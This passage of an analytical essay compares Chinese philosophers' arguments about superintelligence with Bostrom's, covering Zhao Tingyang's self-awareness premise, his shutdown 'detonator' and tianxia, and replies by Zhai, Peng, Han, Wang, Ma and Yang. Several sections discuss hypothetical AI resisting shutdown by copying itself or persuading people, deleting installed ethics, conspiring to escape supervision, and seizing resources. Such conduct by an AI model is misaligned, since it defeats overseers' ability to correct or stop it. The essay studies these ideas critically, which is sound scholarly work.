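The shared example is poor evidence of borrowing, because pi is the standard example of an endless calculation. In a 1967 episode of *Star Trek*, Spock keeps a possessed computer busy by ordering it to compute pi to the last digit, and Zhao's use of pi is much closer to this than to Bostrom's. Zhao also doesn't ask whether an obsessive calculator is harmless, a question Bostrom's example would have given him reason to ask if he had read it.

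He supports the fourth premise with a result in logic. In 1931 the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some statements that the rules can neither prove nor refute. One such statement means, in effect, that the rules cannot prove it. Zhao interprets this as Gödel forcing mathematics to reflect on itself, which it would never have done alone. He concludes that a Turing machine, the abstract model of a computer following fixed rules, will not start reflecting on itself either. He calls a machine that could do so a "super-Turing machine".

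The comparison with Gödel doesn't establish this. Gödel built his statement from ordinary arithmetic, which already allows self-reference. Programs can also read and rewrite their own code without being aware of anything. Zhao could reply that such a program still follows a higher rule that it did not choose. That may be true, but the program could still escape its makers' control, which is the danger in question. The example of pi is weaker still, since a programmer can add a time limit or include in the program the fact that pi has no last digit.

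Because of this premise, Zhao also uses "singularity" in an unusual sense, to mean the moment when a machine becomes self-aware. He accepts that technical progress is accelerating but denies that acceleration leads to the singularity, and he points out that viruses and fish have evolved to near perfection without turning into a higher kind of being. Therefore, neither Kurzweil's extrapolation nor Good's intelligence explosion gives Zhao a reason to expect the event he fears.

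In the 2019 abstract, Zhao says that a machine could do anything it wanted if it invented an all-purpose language equal to human natural language. People can use a natural language to discuss that language itself, as they do in dictionaries and grammar books. Zhou reports the same idea from the book's third chapter, where a machine with such a language could reinterpret and rebuild every program. But being able to describe a rule doesn't make one able to change it, just as a doctor can describe digestion in detail without being able to change how their own body digests food.

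### What would the machine want?

Zhao and Bostrom make opposite predictions about a machine taught to care for people. Bostrom expects the machine to keep this goal, as it would any other. Zhao expects a self-aware machine to treat the installed ethics as a virus and delete them, because they limit its freedom and serve only human interests. If Zhao is right, the effects of value loading would not last even if it succeeded perfectly.

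Zhao never explains why self-awareness would give a machine interests of its own. A machine might know exactly what it was and want nothing. Zhao himself thinks that if a super-AI does appear, the best outcome would be for it to have no emotions or values. He compares such a mind to the Buddha-nature and to the line "I have lost myself" (吾丧我) from the ancient Daoist philosopher Zhuangzi. A mind without preferences has no interests to put first and no reason to delete anything. So even on Zhao's own account, a self-aware machine is dangerous only if it also wants something. This brings him closer to Bostrom than his emphasis on self-awareness suggests. He would still have to show that a machine with goals but no self-awareness is safe.

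Zhao also disagrees with Bostrom about human values. Bostrom thinks the danger is that a machine will lack them, but Zhao thinks a machine would be most dangerous if it learned human desires, emotions and values, because he considers these the source of all hostility. He also asks whose values the machine should learn, since people's values conflict, and he expects it to despise anyone whose values differed from those it had learned.

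Zhao and Bostrom both accept that great intelligence can exist without kindness, which is part of what the orthogonality thesis claims. But Zhao does not state the thesis, and his machine has a narrower range of motives: it either wants nothing or behaves much like an ambitious person. He has no equivalent of Bostrom's paperclip machine, which is single-minded without being selfish.

### Energy and power

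Ding reports that Zhao wanted boundless energy, such as from very efficient solar power, so that people and superintelligence would not compete for resources. His argument resembles Bostrom's instrumental convergence, in which a machine seeks resources because they help with almost any goal, but it starts from scarcity. Zhao regards scarcity and desire as the two main causes of human conflict, and he assumes that machines would need energy and would fight for it if it were scarce, as people do.

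Zhao's argument and Bostrom's differ on whether abundant energy would remove the motive for conflict. Zhao thinks competition over energy ends once there is enough for everybody. But no amount is enough for a machine with an unlimited goal, such as calculating more digits of pi. If the machine began by using as much energy as all of humanity and doubled its use every year, even a supply a million times what humanity uses would be too small after about twenty years.

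Zhao himself gives another reason for doubt when he observes that some goods, such as power and status, are valuable only because few people have them, so no amount of wealth can provide them for everyone. He is writing about people, but a machine that sought power would create the same problem.

Zhao comes closer to instrumental convergence in his discussion of values, where he argues that a machine with preferences will want power in order to act on them. He does not say which preferences, so the argument is almost as general as Bostrom's. This is the best evidence of borrowing in the gamble essay, but Thomas Hobbes made the same argument about people in *Leviathan* in 1651. Hobbes defined power as a person's present means to some future good, and concluded that people never stop seeking more of it. Zhao names Hobbes in the same essay, though in connection with the modern idea of the individual.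 Since Zhao is a political philosopher, Hobbes is at least as likely a source as Bostrom.

### A bomb in the program

Besides abundant energy, Ding's summary mentions a device that destroys an AI system if it tries to modify its own programming. Zhao calls it a "Gödelian Program Detonator" in the gamble essay. Any attempt to change or delete the program, or to delete the detonator, sets it off. Zhao models it on Gödel's unprovable statements, hoping that even a machine able to reflect on itself could not find a way round it. He admits that the idea is a philosopher's fancy and that scientists would have to find out whether anyone can build it.

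The reasoning has a gap, because a statement that is impossible to prove can still be easy to delete. A practical objection is that Good's ultraintelligent machine designs other machines, so it could leave its own program alone and build a successor that has no detonator. The detonator would have to recognise that as an attempt at modification too.

The closest parallel to Zhao's proposal in *Superintelligence* is Bostrom's "tripwire", a mechanism that shuts a system down if a test detects dangerous activity. The two ideas are similar, but an off switch is an obvious safeguard, and Zhao could have thought of it independently. Bostrom's version also lacks Zhao's most specific detail, the link with Gödel.

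Zhao does not trust the detonator either, because a machine clever enough to reflect on itself might get around it. The machine might also develop something like a mental illness and deliberately destroy itself when people depended on it for survival, which could throw civilisation back to a premodern state. He concludes that the only reliable protection is to ban developing all-powerful AI that can reflect on itself. Ding's brief list of conditions does not include this ban, so Zhao may have added it later or Ding may have left it out.

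Zhao illustrates the control problem with *Journey to the West* (西游记), the sixteenth-century Chinese novel about the Monkey King. The gods cannot defeat the Monkey King, and he remains a threat even when they imprison him under a mountain. He stops being a threat only when he becomes a Buddha. Bostrom similarly divides methods of control into those that limit what a machine can do and those that shape its goals. The novel also contains a control device, a golden band that tightens round the Monkey King's head when his master recites a spell, but Zhao does not mention it. A Chinese reader could learn from this story that changing a dangerous being's character works better than imprisoning it, and could apply that lesson to machines without reading Bostrom.

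### *Tianxia* and the singleton

A ban works only if every country obeys it. In his theory of world order, Zhao argues that choices that are sensible for each person or country can add up to a result that is bad for all. He mentions the prisoner's dilemma, which is a precise example of this. Suppose two countries can each build a self-aware machine or refrain. With invented scores, each gets 3 if both refrain and 1 if both build. If only one builds, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Building is better for each country whatever the other does, so both build and each gets 1 instead of 3.

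Zhao's remedy is a global constitution based on *tianxia*, with three principles:

- **Internalisation.** The whole world becomes one political unit, so no country is an outsider whose losses do not count.
- **Relational rationality.** Reducing the harm that countries do to each other takes priority over maximising each one's own benefit.
- **Confucian improvement.** A change counts as progress only if it benefits everyone. Economists speak of a Pareto improvement when at least one party gains and none loses. If three countries go from 10 each to 15, 10 and 10, that is a Pareto improvement but not a Confucian one. Going to 12, 11 and 11 would be both.

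In the example, two countries that followed relational rationality would both refrain from building. But a country that refrains while the other builds gets nothing, so each needs to be sure that the other will refrain. Zhao therefore wants a global authority to enforce limits on dangerous technology, and Zhou reports the 2022 book's claim that only a *tianxia* system can manage such risks.

Countries that can't agree not to build a superintelligent machine will probably find it even harder to agree on a world constitution. Zhao concedes that humanity has not yet invented the politics it needs.

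A *tianxia* government strong enough to enforce the ban would meet Bostrom's definition of a singleton, and so would the machine overlord that Zhao fears. Bostrom uses the word neutrally, and a singleton can be a democracy, a tyranny or a machine. *Tianxia*, by contrast, is an ideal, which Zhou describes as a non-exclusive system that serves the shared interests of people from many cultures. Zhao also wants world government before anybody builds the machine, whereas in *Superintelligence* the singleton may emerge after one AI project has won.

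Zhao set out his theory of *tianxia* in the 2005 book 天下体系 ("The *tianxia* system"), published in the same year as Bostrom's short paper on the singleton and nine years before *Superintelligence*. By the time he wrote about AI, Zhao already had a global political remedy, and he applied it to a new danger.

### The Western sources Zhao names

Zhao's independence from Bostrom would not make his argument purely Chinese. The gamble essay is full of Western names:

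| Subject | Western names and ideas |
|---|---|
| What a human being is | Aristotle, Kant, Marx |
| How people came to think they could remake themselves | Petrarch, Descartes, Berkeley, Hobbes, Kant |
| Why people choose badly | Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two equal piles of hay |
| What machines cannot do | Turing, Gödel, Leibniz, Plato, intuitionism in mathematics |
| Teaching ethics to a machine | Isaac Asimov |
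| World politics | Kant on perpetual peace, Samuel Huntington on the clash of civilisations, Pareto, the prisoner's dilemma |

Of the writers Zhao mentions, only Turing and Asimov wrote about intelligent machines. He does not mention Bostrom, Kurzweil, Good, Yudkowsky or Hawking. He says the thought experiment of a machine that has learned to love people is "perhaps" Asimov's. He seems to be working from memory, so he might also have absorbed something of Bostrom's without remembering its source.

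The English version attributes to "Zeno" a paradox about how anyone can look for an answer without already knowing it. The paradox comes from Plato's dialogue *Meno*, so either Zhao or the translator confused the two Greek names. Using names as evidence of sources can therefore mislead, since anyone who tried to trace this idea through Zeno would look in the wrong place.

Zhao uses Western logic to explain the limits of computers and Chinese classics to argue for the limits that people should set themselves. He takes his moral standard, *shengsheng* (生生), roughly the continuation and flourishing of life, from the *Book of Changes* (易经). Zhao takes this to mean that people must not make anything capable of ending humanity or civilisation. His account of human relationships comes from Confucius, and his view that ethics exists to keep greed in check comes from Xunzi, a Confucian thinker of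 the third century BC.

Drawing on the Bible, Zhao compares people who make a self-aware machine to God. God gave people free will and could no longer control what they thought or did, but this did not endanger him because he remained infinitely stronger. People would be weaker than the machine they made. Hawking's joke and Urban's essay instead compare the superintelligence itself to a god.

### From 2018 to 2026

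The 2018 essay is the earliest of Zhao's writings on AI found so far. It appeared two years after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and about three years after the Chinese edition of *Superintelligence*, so Zhao could have read Bostrom in English or Chinese by then.

Ding's summary does not mention self-awareness. The first dated statement of that premise is in the January 2019 article, which Zhao must have written around the same time as the near-worries essay or soon after. The premise hardly changes after that, and the 2022 book also keeps the detonator and *tianxia*.

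Zhao's confidence in his remedies appears to have declined. In June 2026 he recommended Yang Qingfeng's new book on the risks of superintelligence, writing that every response has its shortcomings and may fail, and that he hopes time will wait for humanity (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, *New Book Release丨Artificial Superintelligence*, 2026). Yang locates the greatest threat in the machine's "autonomous logic", not in malevolence, and warns that even a machine with human values could ruin civilisation by pursuing human goals without limit. This is much closer to Bostrom's argument than anything in Zhao's own essays. Zhao had almost certainly met an argument of this type by 2026, possibly through a Chinese colleague, but he does not say in his recommendation whether he accepts it.

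### Ding's label

Ding puts a question mark in his heading and does not claim in his summary that Bostrom influenced Zhao. He says he had never heard of Zhao until a friend passed him the essay. Ding worked at Bostrom's institute, so he and his friends were likely to notice an essay on superintelligence and compare its author with Bostrom.

If someone at Bostrom's institute picks the Chinese essay most like the institute's own work, the likeness is less surprising, because the essay would resemble that work whether or not any Chinese author had read Bostrom. The newsletter's readers also had few other Chinese philosophers to compare Zhao with. Song observes in *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence* that hardly any of the Chinese philosophers' discussions of AI threats had reached Western-language media. Song directs the Berggruen Institute's China centre and edited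 the English volume of the philosophers' essays.

Zhao's position is closer to Bostrom's than his reasoning is. Both regard superintelligence as a threat to humanity's existence and want to prepare before it arrives. But Zhao rejects the premise from which Bostrom argues that a machine could be dangerous without malice.

### Did Zhao borrow from Bostrom?

Zhao could have borrowed from Bostrom, whose book was famous by 2018. Zhao worked in Beijing, where Han Shuifa cited the book the following year. The two arguments also share several elements, including competition for resources, preferences that lead to a desire for power, an automatic shutdown and a global authority. Zhao does not mention Bostrom in the gamble essay, but this is weak evidence against borrowing, because essayists often leave out their sources. Ding's summary does not list the references in the 2018 essay, so Zhao may have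 cited Bostrom there.

But each of the overlapping ideas has another plausible source. The idea about resources could come from ordinary conflict over scarce goods, the one about power from Hobbes, the one about shutdown from common sense, and the one about global authority from Zhao's own 2005 book. The ratio of 1.3 given earlier for a general fear was invented, but if it also applied to each of these four ideas, together they would raise the probability that Zhao had read Bostrom from 50% to about 74%. That figure is probably too high, because it treats the four ideas as independent, and anyone who imagines a struggle between people and machines is likely to think of several of them.

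The case that Zhao developed his argument independently of Bostrom rests on how its parts fit together. Zhao uses the history of the modern individual to explain why people would build the machine, uses self-awareness to explain why it would rebel, and offers *tianxia* as the political answer. None of these ideas comes from Bostrom. Zhao also treats it as obvious that people can control any machine that lacks self-awareness, a claim Bostrom's book largely argues against. A philosopher who had read the book closely and disagreed would normally give a reason, and Zhao gives none.

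Zhao most likely knew from the general discussion that people in the West feared superintelligence, and built his own argument from material he already had. A reference to *Superintelligence* in the 2018 essay would prove that he had come across the book, but it would not explain why he made self-awareness the source of the danger, since Bostrom's argument does not depend on self-awareness.

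## How other Chinese philosophers reuse, reverse or reject the arguments

Zhao Tingyang thinks a machine becomes dangerous when it becomes self-aware. Two years before Zhao's first known essay on AI, Zhai Zhenming and Peng Xiaoyun had argued that a machine with a mind of its own would be humanity's descendant, and that it would not be a catastrophe if such machines took humanity's place. Other Chinese philosophers reply that people will improve too, that several kinds of intelligence can share a society, or that the usual account of AI's progress is wrong.

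### Conscious machines as descendants

Zhai and Peng cite Bostrom often but reject his conclusion. Their argument runs:

1. A machine that does not draw on quantum mechanics can surpass people only in particular respects, because people build machines to do particular jobs better.
2. Such a machine may pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell it from a person by conversation. It still has no intentionality (thoughts about things) and no qualia (felt experiences).
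3. So it remains a tool, and losing control of it would be like losing control of an aircraft or a dam.
4. A machine with real consciousness would be a person, with the same claim to rights and dignity as anybody else.
5. People who made such a being without designing its individual character would have had offspring by a new method.
6. Offspring replace their parents, so replacement by conscious machines would be a new stage of human evolution.

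Zhai and Peng therefore accept that machines may replace people but deny that this would be a disaster. They redefine both "intelligence explosion" and "singularity" as the arrival of a conscious machine, whether or not it can design a better one. They also turn the control problem into a problem about people. A minority might monopolise the technology and secretly use it against everyone else's freedom, so they want development to stay open to society, with philosophers, artists and social scientists watching for trouble.

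None of this answers Bostrom, whose argument does not require a conscious machine. Zhai and Peng rule out an unconscious machine that surpasses people in almost every field, because they hold that a machine without a mind can only be better at particular jobs. Their reason explains why most machines are narrow, but not why nobody could build a general one on purpose. The comparison with a dam is also misleading, because a broken dam has stopped doing its job and does not resist repair, while Bostrom's machine would be doing its job very well and would have reason to stop people from interfering.

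Zhai and Peng can welcome a conscious successor because somebody would inherit the world. If they are wrong about unconscious machines, their own view makes Bostrom's scenario worse, because a successor without a mind would leave nobody to inherit the world.

Zhai and Peng's reassurance about conscious machines is not very strong either. They admit that the new beings might rebel and conquer the old humans, but compare this to earlier conquests of one people by another, which would hardly reassure the losing side. Parents generally accept that their children will outlive them, but that doesn't mean they accept that their children may kill them. Zhai and Peng attribute the fear of destruction to personal feeling rather than to reasons that hold for everyone. But any rational being, including a machine, could object to being killed, so the objection seems to pass their own test.

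The comparison with offspring also requires that the makers not design the new being's character. Installing human values, the usual answer to the control problem, would at least partly violate that requirement. But parents also try to teach their children values, so the difference may be only one of degree.

The idea of machines as offspring has a Western history. The roboticist Hans Moravec called his 1988 book *Mind Children*, and Zhai and Peng quote him in a note, though only on the exaggerated promises that AI researchers once made to an American defence agency. A possible Chinese source is Lü Naiji's remark that whoever survives is humanity. Zhai and Peng may have borrowed the idea from either or thought of it themselves. Bostrom is an unlikely source, because they use the idea as a reason not to worry.

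Wang Xiaoyang and Ma Xun reach a similar view of machine rights from nearly the opposite theory of mind. They are functionalists, who define a mental state by what it does. On this view, anything that turns a free mouse into a caught mouse is a mousetrap, whatever its parts, and anything that plays the role of pain between an injury and the reaction to it is pain, whether it happens in a brain or a computer. Machine consciousness would therefore not require quantum mechanics.

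Wang and Ma apply John Searle's theory of social institutions to moral status. In Searle's theory, people create a status by declaring that one thing counts as another, as when a piece of paper counts as money. Wang and Ma argue that humans declared their own moral standing and that a self-aware machine could do the same. However, Searle's theory also requires other people to go along with the declaration. A man who declares himself king is not king until enough people treat him as one, so the machine's standing would depend partly on human agreement.

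### Could enhanced people keep up?

Han Shuifa takes the danger more seriously than Zhai and Peng do, and questions the assumption that people will stay as they are. His steps are:

1. AI may develop into an agent that sets its own goals, surpasses people in every respect, and dominates or destroys them.
2. Writers who expect this usually imagine that machines keep improving while people do not.
3. Human nature has never been fixed. Cooked food, shelter and clothing changed early humans' bodies and abilities.
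4. Gene editing, implants and direct connections between brains and computers now let people change themselves deliberately.
5. Every advance in AI so far has been a human achievement, which shows that human abilities are growing as well.
6. People will therefore go on evolving, and competition with artificial agents will push them further.
7. So optimism is reasonable, though nobody can know how the story ends.

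Han imagines the earliest modern humans debating whether to cook their food. Some might have objected that cooking would enlarge their brains, lengthen their lives and make a few of them unfairly clever. If the objectors had won, there would be no one today to worry about AI the way people do.

Han aims this story more at opponents of genetic engineering, especially Hans Jonas and Jürgen Habermas, than at Bostrom. Habermas objects that parents who select a child's genes limit the child's freedom to see itself as the author of its own life. Han thinks such critics mistake the present human condition for a permanent one. He then makes the same criticism of Roman Yampolskiy's account of superintelligence. Han argues that if machine improvement is unstoppable, so is further human evolution.

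Han's inference from better AI to better people is doubtful, since building a crane that lifts more than its designer can does not make the designer stronger. Han also expects people to improve because evolution has not stopped, but he cites Tegmark, who calls biological evolution glacially slow compared with cultural change. Editing reproductive cells would be faster than natural selection, but each round would still take a human generation.

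An equation of Bostrom's helps clarify what Han's argument requires. Wilks quotes it as d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*, where *I* is intelligence, *O* is the effort and skill applied to raising it, and *R* is how strongly the system resists improvement. Wilks calls it decorative, which is fair because nobody knows how to measure *O* or *R*, but it can still illustrate the problem. Suppose people and machines both start at 1 and use all their intelligence to improve themselves, so that *O* equals *I*. Intelligence then grows as *e* to the power *t*/*R*. If *R* is 10 years for machines and 50 years for people, after 50 years the machines are at about 148 and the people at about 2.7. People keep pace only if they are as easy to improve as machines, but experiments on human brains will probably always be slower than experiments on software.

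A brain connected to a computer is Han's best hope, because its owner could buy new abilities and upgrade them like any other product. But nearly all of the growth would be in the computer. In the example, the person would contribute less than 2% of the combined total and might have little control over what the combination did. Han himself warns that others could control or poison a connected brain, or leave a backdoor in it. He adds that if memories could be swapped, it would be unclear who a person was and whether they had free will. An interface powerful enough to keep people competitive would also be an excellent target for a hostile machine.

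Han also expects the best enhancements to be expensive, so a few people might keep up while most fall behind. Competition does not guarantee progress for everyone, since rival species sometimes die out.

Han's reply still corrects an oversight, because a forecast of machine rule should cover what happens to people in the meantime. But he does not answer Good, whose machines take over the design work and then no longer need better human designers to improve. Han also distrusts ethics installed in machines. He thinks an agent able to copy itself could also rewrite its program and might discard the moral rules, as Zhao predicts.

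### One superintelligence or many?

Han takes Bostrom's singleton to mean a world with only one superintelligence, and uses Wilks's ridicule to argue against it. He also makes his own argument that human knowledge and consciousness are the work of groups, so artificial agents that resembled people would have to cooperate and could not live alone.

In his 2019 lecture, Wilks asks why several superintelligences would fight until only one was left, when cooperation, especially with equals, seems a mark of intelligence. He adds that the winner would have to give up creating others in case they turned on it. He thinks Bostrom has drifted here into an imaginary anthropology in which offspring kill their parents.

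Han and Wilks take a singleton to be a single machine, but Bostrom's term covers any single decision-making agency at the highest level. Many machines that settled their differences and acted together could form a singleton, so cooperation among machines might produce the outcome that Han and Wilks think it rules out. Even if machines cooperated with each other, they might not cooperate with people.

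Yang Qingfeng also thinks superintelligence may take the form of a group, but he finds this frightening. He cites Yoshua Bengio's warning that several agents might conspire to escape human supervision.

Wang and Ma are more hopeful about a world with many intelligences. Their argument has seven steps:

1. The standard objections to machine minds, such as those based on felt experience, meaning and Gödel's theorem, all have possible answers.
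2. Artificial general intelligence is nevertheless impossible in principle, because nobody could distinguish it from human intelligence.
3. Superintelligence is possible, because it would be so far above the human level that people could recognise it.
4. Given Kurzweil's forecast, superintelligence will arrive.
5. Future society can take only two forms. Either one kind of higher intelligence exists at a time and each new kind destroys the last, or several kinds live together and benefit one another.
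6. People would have no advantage in a struggle with a superintelligence.
7. They should therefore stop insisting that machines obey them, and start preparing a society that both can share.

The claim about general intelligence rests on a thought experiment. A virus threatens to wipe out humanity but does not affect dogs, so surgeons move human brains into dogs' bodies, and the usual ways of telling people from dogs no longer work. Wang and Ma conclude that the distinction between human and machine intelligence is no more reliable. They compare the problem with baldness, since no exact number of hairs separates people who are bald from people who are not.

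But a boundary can be blurred and still have cases near it. Many men, for example, are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. If nobody could tell a machine's intelligence from a human's, most researchers would call the project a success. Wang and Ma's denial also does little to weaken the Western argument, because Chalmers's version does not need a machine at exactly the human level. The superintelligence they accept would count as "AI" in his argument.

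Their hope for the shared society depends on the difference between zero-sum games, in which one side gains only what the other loses, and positive-sum games, in which both can gain. They use these terms without analyzing a specific game. Suppose that sharing the world gives the machine 6 units a year and people 6, while seizing everything gives the machine 10 and people nothing. The game is not zero-sum, because sharing produces 12 units in total and seizing produces 10, but the machine still does better by seizing everything.

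The result changes if people can retaliate. If a machine that seizes everything gets 10 in the first year, but people then hold it to 2 in every later year, it has 14 after three years, while a machine that shared has 18. If the seizure is permanent, the machine gets 10 every year and always has more than if it had shared. Sharing is therefore safe only if people can still hurt the machine, if they are worth more to it alive and free, or if it cares about them. Wang and Ma say that people would have no advantage over a superintelligence, which makes the first condition hard to meet.

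They do try to meet the last one by recommending laws, independent ethics committees like those in medicine, and machines with compassion and as much human wisdom as possible. So they accept the control problem, and their whole plan depends on solving it.

They do not think evolution settles the matter, since it has produced partnerships, such as that between bees and flowers, as well as extinctions. Wilks uses evolution differently, to argue against Bostrom's idea of fixed goals. He says a species whose goals could never change would be doomed when its circumstances changed. But a machine could keep its final goal and change its methods, as a chess program does when its opponent makes an unexpected move.

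### A further step or a break?

Yang disputes a picture that many Chinese and Western writers share, in which narrow AI grows into general AI and then into superintelligence. He argues as follows:

1. This picture assumes that each stage is a more capable version of the last, and that all of them are tools.
2. A machine that interacts with the world and acts in it is an agent, so it has stopped being merely a tool.
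3. If it learns from its own interactions, it acquires knowledge that does not come from human bodily experience. It becomes a new kind of knower.
4. Such a machine changes the way people exist, and could end their civilisation.
5. Superintelligence is therefore a new agent, an "other" to humanity, and rules written for tools will not be enough.
6. People and machines should form a contract under which both can develop.

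Yang's evidence for the change from tool to agent includes RT-2, a robot-control model from DeepMind that could work out which object to use as a makeshift hammer. He sees this as showing a degree of subjecthood. The ability was unexpected, but the robot was choosing how to do a job a person had given it, which is different from choosing its own goal.

Yang also compares AI's development to bubbles bursting in boiling water. The comparison fits his opponents' view quite well, because water heats steadily before it boils, and a steady increase in ability could likewise produce a sudden change in what a machine does. Good's intelligence explosion and Bostrom's treacherous turn are both sudden changes, so neither idea depends on the smooth development that Yang attacks. His objection is stronger against regulators who expect future risks to be larger versions of today's.

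In a report published in July 2026, Yang and his colleagues go further, rejecting the assumption that AI develops continuously, the sorting of AI into levels of ability or risk, and the view that AI is a tool. They separate practical risks, such as false information and misuse, from "ontological" ones, which change how people live and relate to one another. They also describe superintelligence as having first-person experience and self-awareness. Bostrom's unconscious machine would fit neither this description nor Zhao's.

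Their main example doesn't support a sharp division. It concerns a 36-year-old American who, by their account, became emotionally dependent on Google's chatbot Gemini in August 2025 and took his own life two months later. His father sued Google. If this was an ontological risk, it came from a product already on the market, with no superintelligence involved.

Yang has not entirely dropped the older view. In *超级智能与存在论难题的破解* ("Superintelligence and the resolution of ontological dilemmas"), Yang (2026) approaches superintelligence "from the continuity standpoint", as a future stage of AI, and argues that it may solve problems about existence that lie beyond experience. In his 2025 article, he had already compared it to the god who appears at the end of a Greek play and resolves the plot, but also warned that it might wipe people out.

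### What to do about a catastrophe

In an abstract from September 2025, Yang assesses four technical responses to catastrophic risk:

- **Scientist AI.** Bengio proposes a system that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. Yang reports that many consider this too idealistic.
- **Superalignment.** Yang thinks the idea of giving a superintelligence human values has a sound logical basis, but it requires the weaker party to control the stronger.
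- **Synthetic data.** Training a model on text that other models produced can make it worse, an effect known as model collapse. Developers might use this to slow superintelligence down, though Yang calls the idea controversial.
- **Distillation.** Developers normally distil a large model by training a smaller one to imitate it. Here the aim would be to weaken the superintelligence.

The last two would be hard to put into practice, because a company that wants the most capable machine has no reason to make its own less capable, and one company's restraint does not slow its rivals.

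Yang also considers Zhao's program detonator, the "Gödel bomb", which he says its inventor has abandoned. He proposes instead that the machine should treat human beings as ends, a principle adapted from Kant. He imagines people ordering a superintelligence to shut down. It might freeze in fear, copy itself elsewhere or talk them out of it. A machine that followed his principle would switch itself off for the sake of humanity, which he compares to human self-sacrifice.

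The copying and persuasion in Yang's list are the closest match to instrumental convergence in any of these authors, since almost any goal gives a machine some reason to stay switched on. But another possible source is *2001*, in which HAL tries to persuade the astronaut to stop disconnecting him and says that he is afraid. Fear plays no part in Bostrom's argument, so the list looks at least as much like the film as like Bostrom.

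Yang's proposal describes the machine people would want but doesn't explain how to get it. A machine that put humanity first and understood the order correctly might well shut down, but giving it that goal and making sure the goal lasted is the control problem again. The principle could even have the opposite effect if the machine decided that people needed its help and refused to abandon them.

Several of these writers look to some kind of family feeling to make superintelligence safe. Yang reports Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that people should give superintelligence maternal instincts. Zhai and Peng see the machine as a child. Wilks observes that most religions worship the creator of humanity, and asks why a superintelligence should not feel the same about its makers, even if it knew they were less intelligent. If the orthogonality thesis is right, a machine could be highly intelligent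 and have none of these feelings. Hinton recognises that someone would have to build them in.

Yang and his colleagues prefer a contract between people and machines. A monitoring system would look for ethical friction between them and suspend any disputed action. It would record the conflict in a four-valued logic, whose values are usually true, false, both and neither. People would then decide. The method might work with present-day systems that wait for an answer, but it is unclear who would make a superintelligence wait.

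The report discusses Thomas Hobbes, who argued that people escape a war of all against all by handing their power to a sovereign strong enough to enforce the peace. Nobody would be strong enough to enforce peace on a machine stronger than everyone. Yang's 2025 article is less confident about bargaining, and suggests that people may have to trust a superintelligence unconditionally, as Abraham trusted God, an idea he takes from the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard's account of faith. It is hard to see what a contract would add to unconditional trust, or why a machine that might destroy civilisation deserves such trust.

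### Do the Chinese classics supply the premises?

Song offers a more general explanation for the differences between Chinese and Western writing. She thinks there has been much less panic about AI in China, and gives three reasons:

- Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism do not place people above the rest of nature. Daoist stories are full of immortals, so a digital being might be one more superior creature among many.
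- The *Book of Changes* treats change as the normal condition of the world, and Buddhism teaches that nothing lasts.
- All three traditions ask people to examine and improve themselves, so a philosopher may see human conduct as the real problem.

Song reports that many Chinese philosophers worry about the loss of free will and purpose. She finds Confucians the most alarmed, because they fear that robots that care for the old could weaken the family.

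She gives no survey or count to show that there is less panic. She also says that many Chinese philosophers do not believe machines will surpass people. This suggests a simpler explanation than the *Book of Changes*, since someone who does not expect machines to surpass people has no reason to panic.

Song's principles can also support opposite conclusions about AI. She says that if people should live in harmony with nature, they should guide AI and sometimes suppress it, because it is not natural. She traces a calm acceptance of change to the *Book of Changes*, but Zhao takes his moral standard from the same classic and concludes that the world should ban self-aware machines.

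Han quotes a commentary on the *Book of Changes* to show that the Chinese idea of humanism always included change. But his conclusion would follow without the quotation, because he argues from prehistoric cooking and modern genetics. He also wants to secure humanity's exalted place in the world, the attitude that Song says the traditions lack.

Wang and Ma want to give up a human-centred view, but they draw on Searle and game theory for support. They recommend channelling the danger instead of blocking it. This recalls the legend of Yu the Great, who tamed the floods by digging channels after his father's dams had failed, though they do not mention him and their argument does not depend on him. The calm in the conclusion of Zhai and Peng's article comes from a theory of consciousness and a belief in universal reason.

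Zhao's argument would lose more, because without the duty to keep life flourishing he would need another reason for the ban, and without *tianxia* he would have no world order to enforce it. Song's argument also depends on his point about self-cultivation, that people cannot make a moral machine unless they are moral themselves. Bostrom could agree and still object that good people might build a dangerous machine by mistake.

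Another of Song's premises, taken from Buddhism, is that all sentient beings are equal. This applies to the machine only if it can feel, so it gives no reason to accommodate a paperclip maximizer without feelings.

The classics sometimes supply premises about what people should value and how they should behave, but none of these authors uses them to work out what a superintelligence would do. Song begins with existential risk, a problem that writers in English had already framed, and uses the traditions to explain how Chinese philosophers react to it.

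The table sets the authors against the seven Western arguments. The arguments about a machine's goals have left the fewest traces.

| Western argument | Zhai and Peng | Han | Wang and Ma | Yang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines surpass and replace people | Accept it for conscious machines, deny that it is a catastrophe | Accepts the risk, expects people to improve too | Accept the risk, think a shared society can avoid it | Accepts the risk, hopes for a contract |
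| Intelligence explosion | Altered: the arrival of a conscious machine | Altered: people develop alongside machines | Altered: data and networks speed up AI's growth | Accepts that machines may design themselves, sees a break in kind |
| Accelerating returns and the singularity | Altered: the singularity is a machine with a mind | Mentions it, expects gradual change in people | Accept Kurzweil's forecast | Denies a continuous path |
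| Orthogonality thesis | Absent from the conclusion | Absent | Not stated, but they do not expect compassion to come by itself | Not stated |
| Instrumental convergence | Absent from the conclusion | Absent | Absent | A partial match in the reactions to a shutdown order |
| Control problem | Altered: control the people who own the machines | Accepts it, doubts that installed ethics would last | Accept it, propose laws and compassion | Accepts it, proposes voluntary shutdown and a contract |
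| Decisive strategic advantage and singleton | Altered: a few people may monopolise the technology | Disputes it, with Wilks's help | Altered: one kind of intelligence may replace another | Altered: several machines may conspire |

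## How the Chinese vocabulary was formed

Nearly all of these Chinese essays use words from the Western debate, even those that do not contain Bostrom's arguments about a machine's goals. Zhao, like Zhai and Peng, writes about the 奇点 ("singularity"), but uses the word in a very different sense from Kurzweil.

A foreign term usually enters Chinese in one of three ways. A translator can make a calque, such as 超级智能 ("superintelligence"), from 超级 ("super") and 智能 ("intelligence"). People can give an existing word a new sense, as they did with 对齐 ("to line up"), which now also means making a machine's goals match human values. Or somebody can invent a word, such as Han's 独孤体 ("solitary entity") for Bostrom's "singleton".

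The table gives the earliest dated use found for each main term, though earlier uses may exist. Several dates come from names and titles, including the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence (中国人工智能学会), which dates from 1981, and the Chinese edition of *Out of Control*, a 1994 book by the American technology writer Kevin Kelly. The date for 对齐 comes from a journal article by Chen Ximeng (陈夕朦) and colleagues, which Yang and colleagues cite in their Fudan report. That date is certainly too late, because the article's title already uses 价值对齐 ("value alignment") as a familiar term.

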